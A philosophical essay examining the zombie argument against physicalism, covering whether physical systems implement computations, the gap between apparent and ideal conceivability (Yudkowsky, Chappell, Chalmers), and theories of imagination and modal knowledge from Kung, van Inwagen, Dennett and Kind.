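A different kind of ambiguity is harder to dismiss. Suppose a device has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device computes AND if only high counts as 1, but OR if medium counts as 1 too. Both descriptions are correct, but they group the physical states differently and so track different features of the device. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that, even on Chalmers's account, one system might run several automata at once, each sufficient for a mind, and so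 have several minds. Chalmers accepts that this could happen and proposes to assign a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. That is consistent, but it means that picking out a brain or a computer isn't enough to specify which mind we are asking about.

Philosophers still argue about this in debates over machine consciousness. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". He says that physics is continuous and that only a conscious agent can divide it into a finite set of meaningful states, so computation can't produce consciousness. His argument doesn't depend on biology, so an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of.

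Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that this conflates several things an observer does. One is attaching labels. The same changing voltage can represent Beethoven's Fifth or a series of stock prices, and nothing in the voltage determines which. But an observer also decides where the system begins and ends, which states to group together and which interventions to consider. These choices can be wrong in a way that labels can't, because they imply predictions that can fail when someone interferes with the system. Ma and Kanai argue that once these choices are made, the system's own responses can determine the level of detail at which to describe it.

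They have the stronger argument about labels, since choosing a description does not create what it describes. But their own conclusion depends on first fixing a boundary and a way of grouping states, and in the three-level device both groupings yield true predictions. They also acknowledge that different criteria for the right level of detail can pick out different levels in the same system. So there are facts about which programs a system runs, and it usually runs many. Determining which of them, if any, matters to experience requires a theory of consciousness.

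### Gum in an unused slot

Chalmers's reply also has a drawback. Suppose someone buys Cokes all afternoon using only dimes, while chewing gum blocks the nickel slot. Everything inside the machine happens just as it would have without the gum, yet the machine no longer satisfies its table, because it would not have responded properly to a nickel. Now replace the Coke machine with a computer that is supposedly conscious because of the program it runs. It seems that a fault in a part it isn't using could end its experience.

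The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this kind of objection in 1989. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, summarizes the difficulty: computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. But without the requirement that a system would have followed the program had its inputs been different, a rock again counts as running it. Running a program then amounts to matching the trace of a single run, and Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that every open physical system does this over a limited period.

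Chalmers replies that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does and would not be a cognitive system. This is convincing about thinking, since the ability to think surely includes the ability to respond to questions other than the ones actually asked. It is less convincing about feeling, because a headache doesn't obviously depend on how you would have responded if the phone had rung. Chalmers recognised in 1996 that Maudlin's argument needed separate treatment.

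### "A system that runs the right program"

Which systems count as running "the right program" therefore depends on the standard used. By Putnam's standard, even a rock counts. If outward behaviour and a record of inputs are enough, so does the lazy machine that supposedly checks for primes. Chalmers's standard requires the system's parts to interact in the right way, so it can distinguish between the two versions of the nation of China. If each citizen plays a neuron, the population can share your brain's causal organisation. In Block's original, a single letter on the satellites carries the entire state of the system, so the population has your behaviour and your machine table but need not have separate, interacting parts like those of your brain. A functionalist who follows Chalmers could agree with Block that his nation feels nothing and still believe that the nation of neurons is in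 pain.

Searle's room has a similar gap. He says that the rule book can contain any program, which could be an enormous list of ready-made answers or a simulation of every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Hardly anyone thinks that the list understands Chinese, but that is no reason to think that the simulation doesn't. Someone who pictures a man leafing through a book is probably picturing something closer to the list.

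A formal description such as a program thus fits almost any physical system, unless the philosopher also says what the parts are and how they would affect one another. This is the opposite of the complaint that nothing guarantees that a philosopher's description fits a real system.

This problem doesn't arise for zombies. Your zombie duplicate carries out the same computations you do on both Chalmers's account and Putnam's. Lerchner's view that computation needs a conscious mapmaker seems to have the odd consequence that nothing in a zombie world computes anything, even though its laptops work exactly as well as ours.

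## Conceivability and hidden contradictions

A description can be definite and still contradict itself in a way that is easy to miss. Imagine a village whose barber, himself a villager, shaves every villager who doesn't shave himself and shaves nobody else. If the barber shaves himself, then he doesn't, because he shaves only villagers who don't shave themselves. If he doesn't shave himself, then he does, because he shaves every such villager. "P and not Q" might also hide a contradiction, even if someone filled in every blank in P. If it does, the first premise of the zombie argument is false.

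### Seeming coherent and being coherent

Chalmers treats conceivability as a property of statements. A statement is *prima facie* conceivable for you if, after some thought, it seems to you to pass the test for being conceivable. It is *ideally* conceivable if some possible thinker finds it conceivable with a justification that no better reasoning could overturn. The barber's village is prima facie conceivable for people who haven't asked about the barber, but it isn't ideally conceivable.

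The test comes in two versions. A statement is *negatively* conceivable if reasoning alone does not rule it out. It is *positively* conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation that verifies it, meaning that reflection on the situation shows the statement to be true there. Together the two distinctions give four notions:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | You have thought about it and can't rule it out | You seem able to imagine a situation in which it is true |
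| Ideal | No reasoning, however good, could rule it out | You could fill in any detail of the situation without ever meeting a contradiction |

(Chalmers also separates primary from secondary conceivability, which matters for the step from conceivability to possibility.)

Positive conceivability is harder to achieve than negative conceivability. If you can coherently imagine a situation in which a statement is true, nobody can rule the statement out. But with many mathematical statements, you may be unable to rule the statement out and also unable to imagine anything that would make it true. Chalmers's example in 2002 was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He could rule out neither the conjecture nor its denial, so both were prima facie negatively conceivable for him, even though one of them is false and could not have been true.

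The Riemann hypothesis is an example of such a question being settled. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a certain function, closely connected with the prime numbers, all lie on one line. For 167 years nobody could prove or refute this, so the hypothesis and its denial were both prima facie negatively conceivable. A proof made with AI settled the matter in November 2026, and we now know that the denial was never ideally conceivable. It had been contradictory all along, though some of the best mathematicians in the world had looked for the contradiction and failed to find it.

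Imagination can also fail, as in a puzzle Chalmers cites about grim reapers. You are alive just before noon, and only a reaper can kill you. One reaper will kill you at 1:00 if you are still alive, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on without end, each due half as long after noon as the one before. Each reaper is easy to imagine, but the whole arrangement is impossible. You can't be alive at any time after noon, because infinitely many reapers were due to kill you before then. Yet no reaper can have killed you, because another was always due earlier.

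Chalmers accepts that prima facie conceivability is an imperfect guide to possibility. His argument needs zombies to be ideally conceivable, but people can report only that zombies still seem conceivable after a certain amount of thought.

### Three rules for a party

In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that failing to see a contradiction in the zombie world is weak evidence that there is none. He compares it to failing to see one in the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison still holds, because the hypothesis and its denial both look free of contradiction at first glance, even though only one of them is.

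Yudkowsky also gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has three statements: A implies B, B implies C, and C implies not-A. Let the letters stand for Anna, Ben and Carla coming to a party:

1. If Anna comes, Ben comes.
2. If Ben comes, Carla comes.
3. If Carla comes, Anna stays at home.

Each guest either comes or stays at home, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes:

| Anna | Ben | Carla | Rules broken |
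|---|---|---|---|
| comes | comes | comes | 3 |
| comes | comes | stays at home | 2 |
| comes | stays at home | comes | 1 and 3 |
| comes | stays at home | stays at home | 1 |
| stays at home | comes | comes | none |
| stays at home | comes | stays at home | 2 |
| stays at home | stays at home | comes | none |
| stays at home | stays at home | stays at home | none |

Three of the eight outcomes break no rule, so the rules are consistent. If we add a fourth statement, that Anna comes, none of the eight outcomes fits all four, so the statements contradict one another. Any three of them can be true together, so someone who checks them one at a time, or even three at a time, will find no contradiction.

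Each extra guest doubles the number of outcomes. Twenty guests give about a million, and a hundred give about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a trillion outcomes per second would need about 40 billion years to check that many, roughly three times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods avoid most of this work in many practical cases, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Yudkowsky mentions a standard version of the problem called 3-SAT, in which every rule says that at least one of three things is true, such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays at home". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a vast range of other problems whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

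Rules about infinitely many things, like the rules of arithmetic, can be even harder to check for contradictions. A computer that works through every possible proof will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take. If there is no contradiction, the search may never end.

This seems to be a problem for anyone who claims to see that "P and not Q" is consistent, since P is longer than any list of party rules. But the length of P may not matter. Suppose a thousand rules govern a thousand guests and none mentions Dora. You can add "Dora stays at home" without checking anything, because any outcome that satisfies the rules will still satisfy them if she does. A defender of zombies can argue similarly that physics mentions mass and charge but never experience, so nothing in P contradicts a denial of experience.

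This is too quick, because P doesn't mention water either, and Chalmers thinks that anyone who knew all of P could work out that water is H2O. Our concept of water connects it to things that P does describe, such as what fills the lakes. The question is whether our concept of consciousness also connects it to something in P. Chalmers thinks it doesn't, and an opponent who wants to expose a contradiction has to find such a connection.

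### "Apparently conceivable"

The philosopher Richard Chappell, who defends epiphenomenalism, replied in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay that other philosophers would call what Yudkowsky calls conceivable only "apparently conceivable". In their terms, someone who suspects a hidden contradiction is denying that zombies are genuinely conceivable, which is the type-A view. Philosophers already recognised the gap that Yudkowsky had pointed out.

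Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Zombie Responses* (2008). He thinks the gap is so large that its two sides need visibly different words. He would use "apparently conceivable" for what people learn by imagining zombies, and "logically possible" for what someone has established with a complete model or a logical proof. He also declined the type-A label because it covers a bundle of views he hadn't agreed to.

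Chappell is right about the terminology, since Chalmers's argument starts from ideal conceivability and never claims that whatever seems coherent is coherent. Yudkowsky still has a point that people easily mistake what seems coherent for what is. But his own standard, which requires a complete model, is too strict. A complete model of the party takes one row of a table. Nobody has a complete model of a world in which Germany won the Second World War, yet hardly anyone doubts that Germany could have won. We accept this because we know enough about wars to know that the missing details won't produce a contradiction. It is much less clear that we know enough about consciousness to say the same about zombies.

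Chappell also complained that Yudkowsky had not identified a contradiction. Yudkowsky had only pointed out that the zombie world is strange, and plenty of possible worlds are strange.

### Zombies who write about consciousness

The best candidate for a contradiction comes from Chalmers himself. In a passage of *The Conscious Mind* that Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers describes his zombie twin, who is always talking about consciousness, writes chapter after chapter about its mysteries, and professes a love of deep greens and purples. Chalmers adds, "And yet he has no conscious experience at all!" The twin also rejects materialism, even though it is true in his universe.

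The twin's universe obeys physical laws, so something must explain why he says these things. Consciousness can't be part of the explanation, because he has none. But every process in his brain has an exact counterpart in Chalmers's, so whatever explains the twin's claims explains Chalmers's equally well. The explanation of why Chalmers says he is conscious therefore does not depend on his being conscious. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, a reply to critics, Chalmers calls this the "paradox of phenomenal judgment" and finds it "at once delightful and disturbing", but not obviously fatal.

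Yudkowsky thinks Chalmers should have given up the zombie argument when he saw that zombies would discuss consciousness just as we do. He suggests that zombies seem easy to imagine because we picture consciousness as an inner listener who only hears our thoughts, so we can picture the listener leaving while the thoughts continue. But if you attend to your own awareness and say aloud "I am aware that I am aware", the listener seems to have moved your lips. To conceive of a zombie, you have to suppose that your lips would have moved anyway. This is a good objection to casual reports that zombies make sense, because people tend to imagine zombies driving cars and wincing but not discussing consciousness. It has less force against Chalmers, who considered that case in detail and still saw no contradiction.

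The paradox also threatens Chalmers's claim to know that he is conscious, since the same process that leads him to say he is conscious leads his zombie twin to say it falsely. Chalmers replies that having an experience itself justifies the belief that one is having it. The twin has no experiences, so he lacks that justification. Yudkowsky objects that the part of Chalmers that types his claims still lacks justification. If experience has no effects, that part would have typed the same sentences whether or not they were true, and they are true only because a separate law of nature pairs brains with experiences.

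Chappell sees nothing miraculous in that, because a law of nature makes the match reliable. In *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky answers that the law is an extra postulate, which nothing else in the theory gives us a reason to expect. This is a serious objection to epiphenomenalism as an account of our world, but it shows that the theory is improbable, not that it is inconsistent.

Chappell also denies that the twin is mistaken. He thinks a zombie's words mean nothing, like a copy of Chalmers's book typed by monkeys, so the twin never concludes anything. Yudkowsky replies that one AI could draw a map of Texas and another could fly there and check it against the highways. The map would be accurate or inaccurate whether or not either machine felt anything. Chappell's position has a serious problem, because it seems to make a zombie's remark that it is raining meaningless too. Chalmers avoids this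 problem and counts most of what his twin says about experience as false.

When Chappell asked for the contradiction, Yudkowsky set it out in seven steps, which come down to this:

1. The zombie world contains every cause of anything observable, including whatever makes you say "I think, therefore I am".
2. Your awareness causes your inner speech, and your inner speech can cause you to speak aloud.
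3. The word "consciousness" refers to that awareness, or to whatever makes you say that you have it.
4. So the zombie world contains consciousness.
5. By definition, the zombie world does not contain consciousness.

He thinks the second step is very probably true, and concludes that the zombie world is very probably impossible.

Anyone can find the contradiction in the party rules by reasoning alone, but the second step is a claim about what causes what, which Yudkowsky describes as empirical. He compares consciousness to water, which turned out to be H2O. If he is right about the causes, zombies are impossible in the way that water without H2O is impossible, and people who find them conceivable need not have made a mistake in reasoning. That is close to the type-B view, and it threatens the second premise of Chalmers's argument, that if zombies are conceivable, they are possible.

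The third step suggests a stronger argument. If "consciousness" *means* whatever makes people say that they are conscious, then zombies have it by definition, and the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction. This argument needs no empirical premise, but it relies on the type-A claim, which Chalmers rejects, that our concept of consciousness is a concept of something that plays a certain causal role.

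### Must consciousness be idle?

Chalmers also commented under Yudkowsky's essay that its arguments were aimed at epiphenomenalism, which is easier to attack than the possibility of zombies. He accepts that zombies are possible, but he doesn't favour epiphenomenalism over the alternatives.

If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical. Epiphenomenalism follows only if we also assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause and that no such event has a separate, nonphysical cause as well. Interactionists, who are dualists in the tradition of Descartes, reject the first assumption. They hold that experience is nonphysical but affects what neurons do, so pain makes people say "ouch". Russellian monists avoid epiphenomenalism by holding that experience belongs to whatever underlies the physical properties, so it plays a causal role whenever a brain moves a tongue.

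Yudkowsky replied that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. If experience makes neurons fire, a world without experience lacks some of the causes of the firing. Its zombies would write their papers "for literally no reason", which sounded to him like a world that someone had only half imagined. On Russellian monism, he argued that if you could remove the experience underlying an electron and leave its structure in place, consciousness would again have no effects, though he admitted that he was still confused about this part.

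The disagreement depends on what a zombie world has to copy. If it must contain every cause of everything observable, as in Yudkowsky's first step, then interactionism makes zombies impossible. Chalmers only asks for a world that is physically identical to ours, and an interactionist can say that in such a world the same particles make the same movements, though some of the movements have no cause. That world would be wildly improbable but not contradictory. Many physicists believe that nothing determines exactly when a radioactive atom decays, and nobody refutes them by showing that this is contradictory. So Chalmers is right that the paradox alone doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable.

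However, each way of avoiding epiphenomenalism has a problem. Interactionists have to expect neurons somewhere in the brain to do things that physics doesn't predict, and nobody has found any that do. Russellian monists still have no good account of how quiddities combine into an experience. Dualists who want to avoid both problems are left with epiphenomenalism, which Stout found incredible.

### A conversation with a zombie

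In *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott uses the same facts to argue that the concept of a zombie is the concept of a person. He puts an asterisk before any word that may not strictly apply to a zombie. Zombies *introspect, find Brahms *beautiful and *wonder why physics cannot explain their *experiences. A zombie in *pain *wants the *pain to stop. The *pain comes in degrees, grabs the zombie's *attention and seems to be around its knee, and a torturer can use it to coerce the zombie. McDermott says that however far the description goes, it matches the description of a person except for the asterisks.

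McDermott then imagines telling a zombie that its inner life is empty. The zombie asks whether, if it were like you, colours would be more vibrant and food would taste better, and you have to say no. It asks whether Brahms would sound more beautiful, and you have to say no again, because Brahms already sounds beautiful to it.

His explanation is that people who stipulate that experience is missing haven't removed anything. He compares them to people who believe that dollar bills have an intrinsic value on top of the value people attach to them. These believers imagine a world where the bills lack this intrinsic value but everyone treats them exactly as we do. They think they have removed something from the money, but its only value was always the value people attach to it, which is still there in the imagined world.

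The comparison works for money because a dollar's value consists in how people treat it. Type-A physicalists and their opponents disagree about whether pain consists in what it makes people do and say. The conversation shows that you couldn't explain to a zombie what it lacks, but Chalmers can accept this, since his zombie twin makes all the same claims he does. And two concepts can differ even when no test can tell their instances apart, just as a forged banknote is still a forgery even if it is atom-for-atom identical to a real one.

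McDermott could reply that we can say what is wrong with the forgery (it didn't come from the mint), but that all we can say about the zombie is that it lacks *experience*, a word the zombie uses exactly as we do. This is a good reason to doubt that we understand what we are subtracting when we imagine a zombie, but it doesn't show that the idea contains a contradiction.

Even if someone found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, that wouldn't establish physicalism. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject physical zombies in defense of idealism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and the physical world is how consciousness appears from outside. They think that a living brain is the outward appearance of a conscious subject, so an exact physical copy of a person would have to be conscious. But they allow that an AI system could behave just like a person and feel nothing.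 They add that the argument from the effects of consciousness favors neither physicalism nor idealism, because idealists also believe that consciousness has effects.

They are right about that, but the word "appearance" does not rule out zombies, since a wax apple can have the appearance of an apple. To rule them out, Bekkers and Ciaunica need their stronger claim that a subject and its physical appearance are identical. Like type-B physicalists, they then have to explain why we can so easily conceive of one without the other.

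### Knowing that a case is ideally conceivable

None of these arguments has produced a contradiction that both sides recognise. Whether this entitles anyone to say that zombies are ideally conceivable depends partly on what ideal reasoning is, and Chalmers declines to define it. He considers appealing to an ideal reasoner but isn't sure there could be one, since for every possible reasoner there may be a better one. So he speaks of a justification that no better reasoning could overturn, and relies on our intuitive grasp of "better". His one restriction is that "better" must not mean better at telling what is possible. Otherwise ideal conceivability would be a guide to possibility by definition, and the second premise would be trivial.

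Chalmers argues that the concept of knowledge has the same problem. You don't know something if better reasoning would overturn your grounds for believing it, yet people know things without having defined "better reasoning". This is a reasonable defence when everyone can recognise the better reasoning once they see it, as mathematicians do with a proof. But people disagree about which reasoning is better in the case of zombies. Kirk thinks the reasoning that turned him against zombies is an improvement, while Chalmers thinks it is a mistake, and we can't settle who is right by appealing to a standard that hasn't been defined.

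Chalmers could also appeal to the track record of positive conceivability. People do seem able to imagine a zombie, whereas nobody ever imagined a situation in which the Riemann hypothesis was false. They had merely failed to refute its denial. Chalmers argues that a situation someone has apparently imagined and then thought hard about very rarely turns out to be incoherent. A little reflection reveals the contradiction in the grim reapers case. The best example he can find of a longer-lasting error is Gottlob Frege's theory of sets. In 1893 Frege published a system for arithmetic that allowed any condition to define a set. It seemed sound until 1902, when Bertrand Russell asked him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which has the same problem as the barber.

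This record counts in favour of zombies, but it includes only discovered errors, so a contradiction that is still hidden counts as a success. It also matters how likely people would have been to find a contradiction if there were one. The contradiction in denying the Riemann hypothesis stayed hidden for 167 years, even though mathematicians had a precise statement and agreed about what would count as a proof. Philosophers have been examining zombies under that name for 52 years, with only a placeholder for P and no agreement about what the concept of consciousness involves.

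## Stipulating a situation and imagining one

People who find zombies conceivable usually claim that they can imagine one, not just that they have looked for a contradiction and found none. But imagining often involves a lot of declaring. Someone picturing a glass of water on a table can imagine that the water is poisoned without changing the picture, simply by declaring that it is. If people imagine zombies in the same way, by picturing an ordinary person and declaring that he feels nothing, it is unclear what they could learn from it.

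### Imagining without pictures

The most influential account of conceiving comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in a 1993 paper. On his view, to conceive that something is so is to imagine a situation in which you take it to be true. Supposing requires only a sentence, so you can suppose anything for the sake of argument, even that there is a largest prime number. When you imagine that a pig is flying, you also have a scene in mind, and you can see that the sentence is true in that scene.

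People can imagine a situation without forming a mental picture of it. Chalmers calls this wider ability "modal imagination". With it, people can imagine molecules of H2O, which are too small to see, or Germany winning the Second World War, which is too big to see. They can also imagine an invisible being that leaves no trace, and pairs of situations that would look exactly alike, such as a conscious person and his zombie twin. Chalmers admits that modal imagination is hard to define, but he thinks it is a familiar mental act.

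He needs something like it, because a picture of a zombie is just a picture of a person. Something other than the picture has to make the imagined person a zombie, and the obvious candidate is the thinker's stipulation.

### Pictures and labels

In *Imagination and Modal Epistemology*, the philosopher Peter Kung (2002) gives a theory of what stipulation contributes to imagining. He starts by noting that people seem to imagine impossible things. You can apparently imagine Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens in a fist fight, although they were the same man. On Saul Kripke's approach, you are mistaken about what you imagined. Kung thinks you really did imagine Twain fighting Clemens, and that it was easy because of how imagination works.

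According to Kung, an imagining has two kinds of content. The sensory content is the mental picture, an arrangement of objects and their qualities in space. The assigned content consists of the labels and descriptions you attach to the picture, such as "the one on the left is Twain". *Kung's Modal Epistemology*, a summary of his theory, explains how he thinks each kind bears on possibility. The argument runs roughly like this:

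1. A picture can be evidence that something is possible, because it shows a consistent way of filling space.
2. Labels have almost no limits. The only things you can't imagine by labelling are those you can rule out with certainty.
3. A label is a stipulation, and stipulating something is no evidence that it is possible.
4. So an imagining supports a claim of possibility only if the claim seems true of the pictured scene and you have independent support for every label involved.

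Kung calls a label with this kind of support "authenticated". The support can come from knowing how things actually are, or from being able to picture the labelled thing without relying on further unsupported labels.

Suppose you want to know whether a sofa will go up the stairs. It is 200 cm long and 90 cm high and deep, and the ceiling above the landing is 210 cm high. You picture the sofa standing on end on the landing, with 10 cm to spare. You label what you picture "my sofa" and "my landing", and these labels are authenticated because you have measured both. The picture can still mislead you if you skip a step. If you have to tip the sofa up on the landing, its top corner will rise to about 219 cm on the way. Someone who carefully pictures the whole movement will notice that the sofa jams, even though they chose only to imagine moving it.

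If you picture your zombie twin sitting on the sofa with a book, the picture looks exactly like one of you. You have to stipulate that the twin is physically identical to you, since nobody can picture every particle in a body. You also have to stipulate that it feels nothing, since the picture would look the same if it did. Imagining the zombie from the inside doesn't help. You might imagine darkness and silence, but that is the experience of being in a dark, quiet room, and a zombie has no experiences.

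The labels "feels nothing" and "physically identical to a conscious person" each apply to something real. A stone feels nothing, and you are physically identical to yourself. But the claim that both could apply to the same thing needs support. You don't know of any actual physical duplicate of a conscious person that feels nothing, and you can't picture one without using the labels.

In the version of the argument about a duplicate who sees green slightly differently, you can picture the difference by imagining that grass looks a little bluer. But what you imagine doesn't include your brain, so you are stipulating, without support from what you imagine, that your brain is exactly as it is now.

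Kung doesn't deny that we can imagine zombies, which is easy if imagining takes only a picture and some labels. But he concludes that imagining them offers no evidence for dualism over materialism, and he says the same about imagining yourself as a disembodied soul. This doesn't help physicalists much, because no picture shows that a physical duplicate would have to be conscious either.

Munro and Strohminger, in *Are We Free to Imagine What We Choose?*, discuss "intentionalism", the view that you imagine whatever you intend to imagine. This would make imagining even easier. On this view, if you visualise a building and intend it to be King's College, you have imagined King's College and not a replica, even if the two look the same. If intentionalism is true, someone who intends to imagine a zombie can hardly fail, and we learn nothing from their success except what they intended.

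Kung's theory may be too strict about evidence. He thinks sensory imagination is the best candidate for a source of evidence about possibility, and that neither direct intuition nor a priori reasoning is a real alternative. But you can see that the three party rules are consistent by working through the table of outcomes, without picturing Anna staying at home. A defender of zombies can therefore deny that all the evidence has to come from mental pictures, but then needs to explain what an imagined zombie contains besides the labels.

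### Transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen worries instead that our imaginings leave out the details that matter. He accepts that we know a lot about what is possible. His examples, as given in Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, include that a table could have been two feet to the left and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he thinks we are largely ignorant about possibilities remote from everyday life, such as whether you could exist without anything material existing, whether the laws of physics could have been different, or whether a three-inch-thick sheet of iron could be transparent to visible light.

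You might try to imagine transparent iron by picturing a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize, thanks the people who supported her long search for transparent iron, and holds up something that looks like glass. Van Inwagen says that this doesn't settle whether the world you imagined contains transparent iron. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that the same scene fits a group of scientists playing a joke or conspiring to fool the public. To exclude these alternatives, you would need to imagine the structure of the metal in as much detail as a physicist trying to explain superconductivity would.

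*Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes him making the same point about naturally purple cows. Philosophers confidently say that such cows are possible without considering whether a suitable purple pigment is chemically possible, or whether the genes for it would fit into anything that was really cow DNA.

Van Inwagen compares these philosophers to people in prescientific times who could judge the distance of nearby objects well, trusted their eyes about the sun and stars too, and were badly wrong. He also thinks that philosophers misuse logic. Because a contradiction shows that something is impossible, they infer that anything without a contradiction is possible. Similarly, it would be reckless to settle on an island just because a map doesn't mark it "uninhabitable", if the mapmaker never claimed to have marked every uninhabitable island. This objection doesn't really apply to Chalmers,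 because ideal conceivability also excludes things that formal logic leaves open, such as a prime number that is also a prime minister.

The point about detail is harder for Chalmers to dismiss. Someone imagining a zombie has to rule out that the being is conscious, just as someone imagining the Nobel ceremony has to rule out the joke. We know what sort of detail would do this for iron, because whether a metal lets light through depends on how its electrons respond to light, but there is no agreement about what sort would do it for zombies. Chalmers thinks no amount of physical detail would settle whether the being is conscious, so we can't fault him for leaving it out, but then the imagined being is unconscious only because we stipulate that it is.

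Chalmers's faster-than-light object needs a world with different laws of physics. If van Inwagen's doubts about those laws are justified, we don't know that such a world is possible. The zombie world lacks whatever laws connect brains with experience, and it seems at least as hard to know that those laws could have been absent.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri think that van Inwagen's argument relies too heavily on Yablo's. It assumes that people can learn of unrealised possibilities only by imagining a possible world, and they say it is far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. They also find it unclear whether van Inwagen's description of remote possibilities always matches his examples. These are fair criticisms of his general theory, but imagining the Nobel ceremony would be a poor reason to believe that transparent iron is possible, whether or not possible worlds exist. Strohminger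 and Yli-Vakkuri also defend a weaker claim that they think still supports his advice about method.

### Zombies with sexual fantasies

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, argues that philosophers underestimate what zombies would do and so violate their own definition, which is a worse mistake than leaving out detail. Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, for example, had written that zombies would be highly unlikely to develop words for mental states. But zombies by definition behave exactly as we do, so they would be just as likely as we were to develop such words.

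Dennett noticed a similar mistake among his students. They found it natural to think that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by remembering or expecting pain, and that zombies would breed but wouldn't have sexual fantasies. This might be true of very simple creatures. Dennett uses the word "zimbo" for a zombie with states that carry information about its own states, and any zombie that behaves like a human must be one. A zimbo can reflect on how it reacted to the stove, dread the next burn and ask why pain has to hurt so much.

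Dennett suggests that anyone who thinks they have found a difference between conscious people and zombies should check that it isn't just the difference between zimboes and simpler zombies. This is useful advice, and experiments can test his claim that people tend to fail this check. But the check doesn't refute everyone who claims to conceive of zombies. Chalmers's book-writing zombie twin, for example, is plainly a zimbo. Dennett also allows that some philosophers may not make the mistake, and says he cannot prove his view a priori.

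He also objects that using "stipulative imagination" to remove consciousness while leaving all the cognitive systems intact is like using it to remove someone's health while leaving every bodily function intact. He says anyone who thinks they can imagine this must be confusedly imagining a "health-module" that a body might or might not contain.

Health is plausibly just the body working properly. Chalmers will deny that consciousness is like that, as with McDermott's dollar bills. Even so, a person who believed in health-modules could imagine a body without one, and would feel they had succeeded. So the feeling that you have taken something away in imagination is no reason to think there was a separate thing to take away.

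### Learning from imagination

Imagining can sometimes teach us something. In 3:16 AM's *The Compatibilist Imagination*, the philosopher Amy Kind distinguishes instructive uses of imagination, such as planning and solving problems, from uses that let us escape the world, such as daydreaming. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Kung think the difference is one of degree and depends on how tightly we constrain what we imagine. In *Imagining Under Constraints*, Kind (2016) argues that imagination can justify beliefs about the actual world if we let the facts constrain it.

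Egeland (2019), in *Imagination Cannot Justify Empirical Belief*, paraphrases her two conditions. The Reality Constraint requires you to imagine the world as it really is in all relevant respects. The Change Constraint requires that, when you imagine something being different, you follow all the relevant consequences of the change and no others. In the sofa case, you satisfy the Reality Constraint by getting the measurements right, and the Change Constraint by imagining the sofa tipping through its whole arc without shrinking or bending.

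Kind's best example is the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who redesigned the dip vat, a bath of pesticide that rids cattle of parasites. Cows often panicked when they entered the old vats. Grandin imagined the vat from a cow's point of view, worked out what was wrong and designed a better one entirely in her head. She was confident it would work before she saw it in use, and Kind thinks her imagining justified that confidence.

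Egeland objects that all of Grandin's justification came from her knowledge of cows and vats. Imagining the new vat helped her see what that knowledge implied, but it gave her no new information about the world. Kind replies that however much Grandin already knew about cows, she could have learned something by watching a rival's vat in use, so she could also learn from imagining one. Egeland answers that watching a vat supplies new information but imagining one doesn't. He seems right about where the information comes from, but we may still learn from imagining. People learn a great deal from mathematical proofs, which also only bring out what follows from their assumptions.

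Kind and Egeland agree that Grandin's imagining was useful only because facts about cows constrained it. Facts that could constrain the imagining of a zombie in the same way are hard to find. As far as anyone knows, a healthy, awake human brain always comes with experience, so a thinker who obeys the Reality Constraint will expect a physical duplicate to be conscious, as most dualists do.

To imagine a zombie, we have to imagine a change, the removal of experience, and work out its consequences. But people disagree about the consequences. A physicalist who identifies experience with a brain state will say that the brain has to change too, so the result isn't a physical duplicate. An interactionist will say that some of the duplicate's movements lose a cause, and an epiphenomenalist will say that nothing else changes. Nobody can apply the Change Constraint here without first deciding how experience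 is related to the brain, which is the question the thought experiment was supposed to help answer.

Success with cows and sofas might not carry over to zombies. Philosophers invoke imagination to explain how we understand other minds, pretend, engage with fiction and judge what is possible. In *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination*, Kind (2013) concludes that no single mental activity can do all of this.

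### Statements that resist

Chalmers argues that imagining a situation takes more than entertaining a description of it. Otherwise, you could imagine anything by adding more sentences. But you can entertain many descriptions that imply an unsettled mathematical claim, for example, without having any intuition of a world in which the claim is true. You might picture experts announcing that somebody has proved it, but Chalmers says that this scene contains only evidence for the claim and doesn't verify it. Van Inwagen makes the same objection to the Nobel ceremony.

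This is a good reason to think that modal imagination is a real ability, but Chalmers also has to show that people use it when they imagine zombies. His own standard for verifying makes this doubtful. By that standard, a situation doesn't verify a statement if it is coherent to suppose that the situation obtains and the statement is false. If you imagine your twin's body down to the last particle and leave open whether he feels anything, it is coherent to suppose that he is conscious. So the physical part of the situation doesn't verify "he feels nothing", and you have to add that yourself.

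Once you stipulate that the creature you are imagining lacks consciousness, that claim is trivially true in the situation. You can still check whether the situation stays coherent as you add details, but this amounts to looking for a contradiction. For zombies, positive conceivability therefore seems to provide little evidence beyond what negative conceivability does. That weakens the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis, because the contrast depended on people being able to imagine a zombie but not a situation in which the hypothesis is false.

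Chalmers could reply that the same is true of the invisible being that leaves no trace. A room that contains one looks just like a room that doesn't, so "it is here" is only a label, yet most people would accept that both rooms are possible. He could then ask why a label is good enough in that case but not for zombies.

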